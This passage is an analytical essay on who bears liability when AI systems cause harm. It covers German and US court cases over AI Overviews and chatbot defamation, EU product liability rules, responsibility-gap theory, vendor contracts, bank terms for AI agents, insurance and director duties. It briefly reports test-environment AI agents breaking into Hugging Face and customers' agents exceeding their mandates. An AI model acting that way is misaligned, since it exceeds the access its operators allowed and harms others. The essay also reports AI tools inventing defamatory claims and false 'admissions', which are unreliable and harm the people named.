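Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's application against AI-generated search texts. The company objected to overviews that named its brands and pointed readers to "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate them. It argued that Google was using its trademarks to promote the imitations and was competing unfairly.

According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the Berlin court found that a reasonable user sees such an overview as a way to find information, not as Google's advertising. Google doesn't sell perfume, each statement in the overviews linked to a matching search result, and there was no sign that Google had favoured particular sellers.

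*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that if Google is liable for every overview as a publisher would be, it will have a reason to suppress too much. It also cites an EU code of practice that asks AI providers to be transparent and reduce risks but doesn't treat them as having written every output. The worry about suppression is reasonable, but the code is weaker support because it wasn't written to decide who is liable when a false statement harms a business.

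The two rulings can both be right. Trademark liability depends on whether a company used a sign to market its own goods, not on whether it said something false. The perfume texts also largely matched their sources, while the Munich texts included invented claims. Neither ruling settles who would be liable for an overview that accurately summarises a false newspaper article.

Vetrugno lists Hamm and Munich with two earlier cases, from Frankfurt and Hamburg, and sees German courts converging on liability. The trend is real but less uniform than the list suggests, because the list leaves out Berlin and the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the Frankfurt judges dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

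### Proving fault in the United States

The German claimants wanted the companies to stop, which did not require proving that anyone was careless. Fault matters much more in American defamation law, particularly when the claimant is well known. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence.

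The rule dates from 1964 and suits newspapers, where an editor reads an article before it appears. The claimant's lawyers can ask what the editor knew and look for a warning the editor ignored. With a chatbot, nobody reads the answer before the user does. An engineer may know that the system invents facts about one person in a thousand but know nothing about the claimant. The system has no state of mind that a court could examine.

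Robby Starbuck, an American activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in October 2025. He alleges that Google's AI tools generated false claims about him, including that he had been accused of rape, had a criminal record and took part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. The complaint lists 22 false outputs from August to October 2025. On 24 July 2026, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

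The Delaware judge has not found Google liable. At this stage the court had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and decide only whether the claim could conceivably succeed, which is an easy test to pass. The parties will now exchange evidence, and Starbuck will eventually have to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that the particular people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. Showing that the company as a whole could have known the statements were false won't be enough.

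Starbuck's best argument is that Google had notice of the problem. Its legal department received letters about it on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. If the letters described the same false claims and reached people who could have stopped the outputs but did nothing, a jury might infer that those people knew. But nobody has yet shown the court what the letters contained. Adams also left open whether the legal department counts as responsible for what the AI tools write.

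Other parts of the complaint are much weaker. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI "admitted" to deliberate bias and to showing 2,843,917 users false statements about him. Adams let both allegations stand for now because nobody had produced evidence about what information the system has about its own design. A language model can easily generate a false admission, and including an exact figure doesn't make it more reliable. Google's server logs would be far better evidence of how many people saw the claims.

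Google relied on a case brought against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters over a ChatGPT answer that linked him to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had shown warnings about its accuracy and partly because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Adams found the case different because the Georgia judge had ruled after seeing the evidence. Google's warnings were not yet before the Delaware court, so their effect remains undecided.

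According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot when Starbuck sued Google. Section 230, a US law, normally protects websites from liability for what their users post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion that includes the law professor Eugene Volokh, the speakers explain why Section 230 doesn't cover text that a company's own AI generates. None of Google's three arguments for dismissal relied on Section 230.

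California has partly ruled out unpredictability as a defence. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a 2025 state law, AB 316, which bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. In practice, it will have to base that argument on its tests and safeguards, which is more useful to a court.

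DLA Piper also suggests that the Canadian and German decisions amount to strict liability for chatbot statements, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. That description doesn't fit Moffatt, because the tribunal found a lack of reasonable care. It fits Aesthetify better, but the remedy there was an order to stop, which costs a company much less than damages would.

### Strict liability for software from December 2026

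The EU's product liability rules don't require proof of carelessness. The rules date from 1985 and were revised in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

The directive makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a remote server. A manufacturer is liable if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect and causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so it could cover an AI agent that deletes a family's photographs but would not cover one that deletes a firm's accounts.

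Claimants would often struggle to prove a defect inside a model with billions of weights. The directive therefore lets courts order the company to disclose evidence, and a company that refuses faces a presumption that its product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut the presumption, but it will have little evidence for doing so if it has kept no record of the prompt, the model version and the documents the system retrieved.

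The directive doesn't cover pure financial loss, meaning money lost for reasons other than injury or property damage. Suppose a travel company sells a trip-planning app under its own name, and the app's chatbot wrongly tells a traveller that a destination requires no yellow fever vaccination and poses no risk of the disease. The table compares two possible outcomes of this wrong answer.

| | The traveller catches yellow fever | Border staff send the traveller home |
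|---|---|---|
| Is the software a product? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the damage count? | Yes: the illness, and the lost earnings that result from it | No: the €2,000 cost of the trip is pure financial loss |
| Defect | The traveller must prove one or show that it is likely enough for a presumption | The court never reaches this point |
| Causal link | The traveller must show that a correct answer would have led to a vaccination | The court never reaches this point |
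| Proof of carelessness | Not necessary | Depends on the other law the traveller uses |
| Likely result | A good chance of compensation | No claim under the directive, though perhaps one for breach of contract or misrepresentation |

Even the sick traveller could face a difficult argument, because the directive covers software but not information as such. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A travel company might likewise argue that its app worked normally and merely contained bad information. The traveller would answer that the software's purpose is to produce reliable information. The traveller has the better argument, because the software generates the text rather than just carrying it as paper does, but courts have not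 yet decided the point.

A company also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone, not just the company, to discover the defect. Countries may exclude this defence. Since hallucination is a familiar fault, a company could hardly use the defence by arguing that nobody had predicted the exact sentence its AI produced.

Most of the harm in the court cases would fall outside the directive. Moffatt lost money, while the publishers and Starbuck complained of damage to their reputations. Many wrong answers from an HR assistant or a bank's chatbot would also cause only financial loss.

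### The withdrawn directive and the argument in Parliament

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would still have required claimants to prove fault but made the proof easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI's output. This might have helped some people with purely financial losses, depending on national law. The traveller at the border would still have had to show what the travel company did wrong.

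Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake" and wanted the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay, and wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which do not yet apply, and that Europe needs less regulation.

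Kokalari has a point about timing, since companies are still preparing for rules that the EU has only just postponed. But fully enforcing the AI Act would prevent some harm without compensating victims of the rest. The Munich judges found that the Act only lets victims complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any rights they already have under national law.

From 9 December, software that injures somebody will fall under much the same rules as a charger that explodes, so the comparison with a phone charger helps the other side less than it seems to. The remaining gaps concern lost money, lost reputation and damage to businesses. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a test environment, not a product on sale, and the victim was a company, so the revised product rules would probably not have helped it. OpenAI's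 chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, so the idea is no longer confined to the left of the Parliament.

### Build control, withdraw, disclaim or settle

Supporters of liability expect it to make companies safer, because a company that pays for harm has a reason to prevent it. Whether it does depends heavily on how many victims claim compensation. Suppose a company's chatbot answers a million questions a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If each wrong answer costs a customer €200, the harm totals €200,000 a year. The chatbot saves the company €150,000 a year in staff time, and a filter that checks answers against the company's policies would cost €30,000 and halve the errors. The table shows what the company gains or loses each year (the figures are invented).

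| The company's choice | If every victim claims | If 5% of victims claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the chatbot as it is | −€50,000 | +€140,000 |
| Add the filter | +€20,000 | +€115,000 |
| Withdraw the chatbot | €0 | €0 |

The filter pays for itself only if more than 30% of victims claim. Few people will go to a tribunal over €200, and many will never learn that the answer was wrong. Strict liability makes each claim easier to win but doesn't help victims who never bring one. Cases like Aesthetify's partly solve this problem, because a consumer association can sue without waiting for an injured customer, and the possible fine is far larger than any one customer's loss.

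Full liability could also go too far. If the filter didn't exist and every victim claimed, the company would withdraw the chatbot. Customers would then lose the 999,000 correct answers, whose value to them doesn't appear in the company's accounts. A company could instead block only the riskiest topics, which would often be sensible, since a bank's chatbot, for example, doesn't have to give tax advice.

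If Google removed every overview that its linked sources didn't support, it could also lose many correct ones. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi in which overviews from the Gemini 3 model were right 91% of the time, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. A filter for unsupported answers would therefore have removed correct overviews making up about half of the total (0.91 × 0.56 ≈ 0.51). Google could limit such a filter to accusations against named people and companies, where mistakes do the most damage and users lose little if an overview is missing.

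Courts disagree about how much disclaimers should protect companies. Disclaimers helped OpenAI in Georgia, but the Hamm judges did not accept that consumers generally know how unreliable chatbots are. The Munich judges remarked that the overview carried no warning, which leaves open whether a prominent one would have changed the result. Disclaimers are cheaper than filters but don't prevent errors. If a line of text under every answer were enough to avoid liability, most companies would add one and spend nothing on accuracy. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the warning changed what users did.

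Settlements are harder to assess because outsiders seldom see the terms. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement about the Capitol riot. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck went on to advise Meta on AI bias. The settlement produced no ruling that others could use, and it doesn't show whether Meta's chatbot now makes fewer false statements about people who can't afford to sue.

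American law may discourage a company from looking for errors. Because a public figure has to prove what particular employees knew, a company could prefer to keep complaints with its lawyers and away from its engineers. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as recklessness, but that is also hard to prove. German law gives companies less reason to stay ignorant, because a court can order them to stop regardless of what they knew.

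No study has measured whether liability reduces the error rates of AI systems, so the cases are the best available evidence. They show companies repairing only the fault that somebody complained about. Aesthetify acted at once, before any court was involved, but its filter removes only one word, so the chatbot could still exaggerate how many operations a doctor has performed. The filter also blocks the word for colleagues who really are specialists. It would have been better to let the chatbot quote qualifications only from a list that a person had checked.

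Grünecker advises companies to trace answers to their sources, investigate complaints and correct or suppress false outputs. A company that followed this advice would be better able to defend itself and to find the next error. But neither German court ordered the company to contact people who had already read the false answers. Aesthetify could have contacted anyone who booked an appointment through the chatbot, if it had kept the conversations.

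## How responsibility is divided among vendors, employers, staff and insurers

When a court orders a company to pay for a chatbot's false answer, it seldom has to decide who should have prevented the error. The vendor trained the model, a manager bought it, an engineer wrote its instructions, and an employee may have approved the text. Each can point to a part of the process that someone else controlled. One philosopher has argued that sometimes none of them is responsible.

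### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave.
2. The behaviour of a machine that learns depends on its data and experience, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control it.
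3. Nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do, and blaming somebody anyway would be unjust.

In older software, a programmer wrote every instruction and could answer for the result, whereas the maker of a learning system only sets up a process that produces the behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility will sometimes fail.

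The second premise is weaker for most office tools than for machines that keep learning during use. A language model's weights usually stay the same between updates, so a company can at least estimate the error rate of the version it plans to use.

An obvious reply to Matthias is that people can control whether they use an unpredictable system. A dog owner can't predict when the dog will bite, but can decide whether to let it off the lead in a playground. This reply succeeds in most office cases. Chatbots are widely known to make false statements, and an HR department that deploys one could have published a searchable policy page instead.

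The reply works less well when deploying the system was the right decision. If a hospital's doctors miss 50 tumours in every 10,000 scans and its new software misses only 20, one of those 20 patients may still have a tumour that a doctor would have spotted. That patient has been harmed, but it is hard to say what the hospital did wrong. Matthias may therefore be right that nobody is to blame for some harms, but the hospital can still owe the patient an explanation and compensation, just as many governments pay people injured by vaccines without looking for a culprit.

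It may also be unclear who decided to deploy a system. Suppose a company committee approves an assistant in May, the IT department lets it send emails in June, and the vendor replaces the model in July. If the assistant then sends a harmful email, all three contributed, but none of them chose the system as it was when it sent the email. The company created this problem by not requiring one person to approve every change.

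### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly the plane by hand in confusing conditions.

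An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. There was reason to blame Vasquez, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

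An employee who signs off AI drafts can end up in a similar position. Reviewing 150 letters in a seven-and-a-half-hour day leaves three minutes for each, including time to open the client's file. If a wrong date gets through, the manager may call it human error and issue a warning. A fairer test is whether a competent replacement with the same quota would have caught it. Reviewers often miss plausible errors, so the replacement may well have missed it too, in which case disciplining the employee will not make later letters safer.

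Some people who sign AI-written work deserve the blame for its errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had signed the filing without checking that the decisions existed, although checking is part of a lawyer's job and would have taken minutes with a legal database.

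An instructor who acts on an AI detector's score is partly responsible for the outcome. The instructor can ignore the score and talk to the student, but cannot check how the software produced it. The professor in the Adelphi case had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. A university that displays a score beside every essay and tells instructors not to rely on it protects itself more than its instructors. It could instead hide the scores from instructors and let only a trained officer request one.

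### One wrong letter and four contracts

In an invented example, an accounting firm pays an AI vendor €24,000 a year for software that drafts letters to clients. One letter gives the deadline for claiming a tax relief as 31 March instead of 31 January. An employee approves the letter, and the client misses the deadline and loses €300,000. The firm owes its client careful advice, whoever or whatever drafted it, so the client claims the whole sum from the firm.

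The firm seeks compensation from the vendor. In their 2025 commercial terms, OpenAI and Anthropic generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Both promised to defend business customers against claims that outputs infringed copyright, but this firm's client is complaining that the letter was wrong. Anthropic's terms also made customers responsible for deciding whether an output was suitable and whether it needed human review. Under terms like these, the firm would probably recover nothing unless it could show that the vendor had broken a specific promise.

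The firm's professional liability insurance has an excess of €25,000, which the firm pays itself. The table compares four outcomes.

| Who bears the €300,000 | Insurance covers AI errors | Insurance excludes AI errors | Exclusion, but the vendor broke a promise | The same, with a cap of ten years' fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | €0 | €0 | €24,000 | €240,000 |
| Insurer | €275,000 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
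| Accounting firm | €25,000 | €300,000 | €276,000 | €60,000 |

The table omits the employee because employers seldom recover such sums from staff. German courts, for example, generally make employees pay nothing for slight carelessness and only part of the loss for ordinary carelessness. A formal warning is a common response, perhaps because it costs the firm nothing, but it doesn't correct the other letters with the same mistake.

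The vendor has a reasonable argument for capping its liability. If it has 1,000 such customers and 1% of them lose €300,000 each in a year, covering the ten losses would cost €3 million, or €3,000 per customer, which it could add to the price. But if a bad update gave every customer the wrong deadline and each had one client who lost €300,000, the total would be €300 million, or 12.5 times the vendor's annual revenue from these customers.

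A cap on the vendor's liability does less to encourage prevention when only the vendor could have prevented the loss. The accounting firm can check letters against a list of deadlines, but it can't test a new model that the vendor installs overnight without notice. A sensible contract would set a higher cap for losses caused by unannounced changes and let the firm return to the previous version.

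Larger customers can get better terms. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* requires outside companies that access customers' account data to compensate the bank for related losses, including those from a data breach at anyone they shared the data with. The bank's February 2026 letter to its AI suppliers, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws*, addresses their legal duties. A small accounting firm would be unlikely to change anything by sending such a letter to OpenAI.

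### When a customer's agent empties the account

JPMorgan and Citi also pass risk to their customers. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that under terms JPMorgan changed on 27 October, a customer who lets an outside AI agent into an account accepts all the risks and losses, even if the agent does something nobody intended. Citi's new terms make customers bear the loss if the agent leaks their password or is hacked.

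Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent exceeds its mandate. To end this responsibility, customers must withdraw the agent's permission, notify the bank, and keep proof that they did so. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the agent carries on even though the customer can prove it received an order to stop.

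American law limits what these terms can achieve, though it is unclear by how much. If a thief uses a stolen bank card and the customer reports the loss within two business days, the customer generally loses no more than $50. The limit doesn't apply to transfers by someone the customer gave access to, until the customer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised. Suppose an agent told to pay a $400 electricity bill sends $4,000 to a stranger. If the agent counts as someone with access, the customer could lose the full $4,000 rather than $50. CBA, the trade association for American retail banks, says customers may be liable in such cases. According to Colliander, no court or regulator had decided the question by late November.

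The banks apply the reply to Matthias to consumers, who choose to let an unpredictable system into their accounts. Banks can't inspect outside agents and have good reasons to keep some of them out. Hong (2026), in *You don't want rogue agents*, reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, considers outside agents too risky for clients and the bank, and that the bank blocks those it detects using customers' passwords.

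But the reply is much weaker for a customer than for a company. A company can test a system on 3,000 questions before using it, while a customer tells an agent to pay the bills and sees only the result. The agent's developer, which could do most to prevent the error, isn't a party to the bank's contract with the customer. Banks also have a commercial reason to discourage outside agents, since an agent that moves savings to whichever bank pays the most interest would raise their costs. Citi's new terms don't apply to its own agents. This is fair insofar as Citi controls them, but it also gives them an advantage over outside agents.

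PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents onto customers. Technical limits could make this question less important by preventing some of the losses. Hong describes how Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets customers connect ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to its investment platform. The assistants can prepare trades, but the customer must approve each one. The assistants also can't make payments or withdraw money, so they can't send $4,000 to a stranger, regardless of the contract's terms.

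### Why insurers are leaving AI out

An accounting firm that can't recover its loss from a vendor would normally rely on insurance. But *Why AI risk management starts with a written policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers are excluding generative AI from standard business policies, sometimes by quietly adding an exclusion at renewal.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and certain other harms such as libel. The broadest exclusion removes cover for all three when they arise from generative AI, while a narrower one removes it only for libel and similar claims. A small business whose chatbot falsely called a competitor a fraud could lose its cover under either. Bad advice usually falls under professional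 liability insurance, so the accounting firm needs to check that policy separately.

Insurers, like vendors, worry about the bad update because it can cause many firms that use the same model to make the same mistake on the same day. By contrast, house fires in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many there will be.

"Arising out of" is also vague enough to cause disputes. If the software drafted the tax letter and the employee rewrote half of it, the insurer could blame the AI and the firm could blame the employee's carelessness. The log that lets the firm find other clients with the wrong deadline may also give the insurer a reason to refuse the claim. The firm should still keep its logs, but before renewal it should get the insurer to state in writing how it treats AI drafts that a person has approved.

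An insurance exclusion gives the firm a stronger reason to prevent errors, because the firm must cover the whole loss itself. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, which limits the incentive. If an error causes a €300,000 loss and the firm has only €100,000, the client will lose the other €200,000.

Insurance can improve control when the insurer checks the system before selling the policy. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London insurers that pays when an AI system performs well below a level measured at the start. Someone therefore has to measure the system's accuracy, which many companies never do. The cover would be less useful for a rare error by a system performing as expected, and the wrong tax letter may be such an error.

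### Whether a board can plead ignorance

Tim Davis, an insurance broker quoted by Rosanes, warns that AI errors can also lead to claims against a company's directors. Davis's firm sells insurance and stands to gain from this warning, but the legal risk exists. Delaware law matters most because the state is home to two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

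Directors of Delaware companies have a duty to monitor, called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. As the state's Supreme Court restated it in 2006, directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Shareholders bring the claim on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company, so the accounting firm's client would get nothing.

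Shareholders must show bad faith, which is very difficult. Directors who read their reports and make an honest misjudgment are not liable. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a claim proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had followed various food-safety rules, but the board had no food-safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report to it on the subject. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, food safety was too important for the directors to leave entirely to others.

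Under this standard, directors don't have to know why a model wrote "31 March", which its own developer may be unable to explain, and Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on experts. But a director needs no technical knowledge to ask how many wrong letters the company found last quarter, how long they stayed in use and who can switch the software off. If a bank's directors let AI agents move customers' money and never arranged to receive this information, the model's complexity would be a poor defence.

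The duty probably demands much less of a board whose company uses AI to write advertisements. Delaware judges are reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks, which usually include an AI tool that merely loses money. Still, *Caremark* gives boards a better incentive than American defamation law does, since defamation law can reward a company for keeping complaints away from its engineers. Under *Caremark*, a board risks breaching its duty if it avoids all reports for fear of what they might contain.

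### Delaware's plan for firms that run themselves

All of these rules assume that a company has people in charge. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new legal structure, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms.

The best argument for such an entity is that it would give victims somebody to sue. If an AI agent runs an online shop and sells dangerous heaters, a customer might otherwise spend years finding out who set up the agent and from which country. A registered entity would have a name, an address for legal papers and its own assets. The state could also require it to hold a minimum amount of money, carry insurance and keep records, and could dissolve it if it broke the rules.

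The main objection is that the founders could keep the profits and leave the losses with the entity. An AIC with €10,000 in the bank could pay only a thirtieth of the accounting client's €300,000. Ordinary companies can be short of money too, but their directors know they may face a lawsuit, a ban or prison, whereas the threat of a fine does not deter software. Air Canada failed to persuade a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a company that moved its chatbot into an AIC might hope to succeed with the same argument.

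Compulsory insurance would answer part of the objection, but the state would have to find insurers willing to sell it while others are excluding generative AI. The state would help more by making the founders liable for any loss that the entity can't pay, and by requiring each AIC to name a person who can shut it down. With those conditions, the entity would be useful as a register. It would also be less autonomous and probably less attractive to the people who want one.

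### What a named owner needs

Companies can already appoint a named person to answer for each AI system, but Chaturvedi and colleagues found that deployments routinely lack one. They also found that writers on human oversight often fail to specify who reviews the system's output, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule it.

Naming an owner on a form could simply create another moral crumple zone. At the accounting firm, the owner would need the authority to stop the software from writing about deadlines, and to do so without first asking IT or the partner who bought it. Frimpong's hypothesis that governance reduces control is most plausible where several departments can object but nobody has the authority to act. The owner would also need to see clients' complaints and the log of letters, and to get advance notice of model changes, which the firm has to secure in its contract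 with the vendor.

Managers also need enough time to oversee their AI systems, which is the easiest requirement to forget. A manager who is responsible for 30 systems and has six hours a week for them can give each one 12 minutes. That is enough to read a summary but not to find out why complaints have doubled. The firm could give the manager fewer systems or more hours, and it needs a deputy to cover holidays because the systems keep running while the manager is away.

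The firm can check the arrangement by asking the owner to switch the system off without warning anyone else. If the owner has to call other people first, the firm should either give the owner the authority or put the name of someone who has it on the form. If it does neither and the system sends a wrong letter, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever withheld the authority, information or time the owner needed. The same applies when a university holds an instructor responsible for a detector that the instructor cannot test or turn off.
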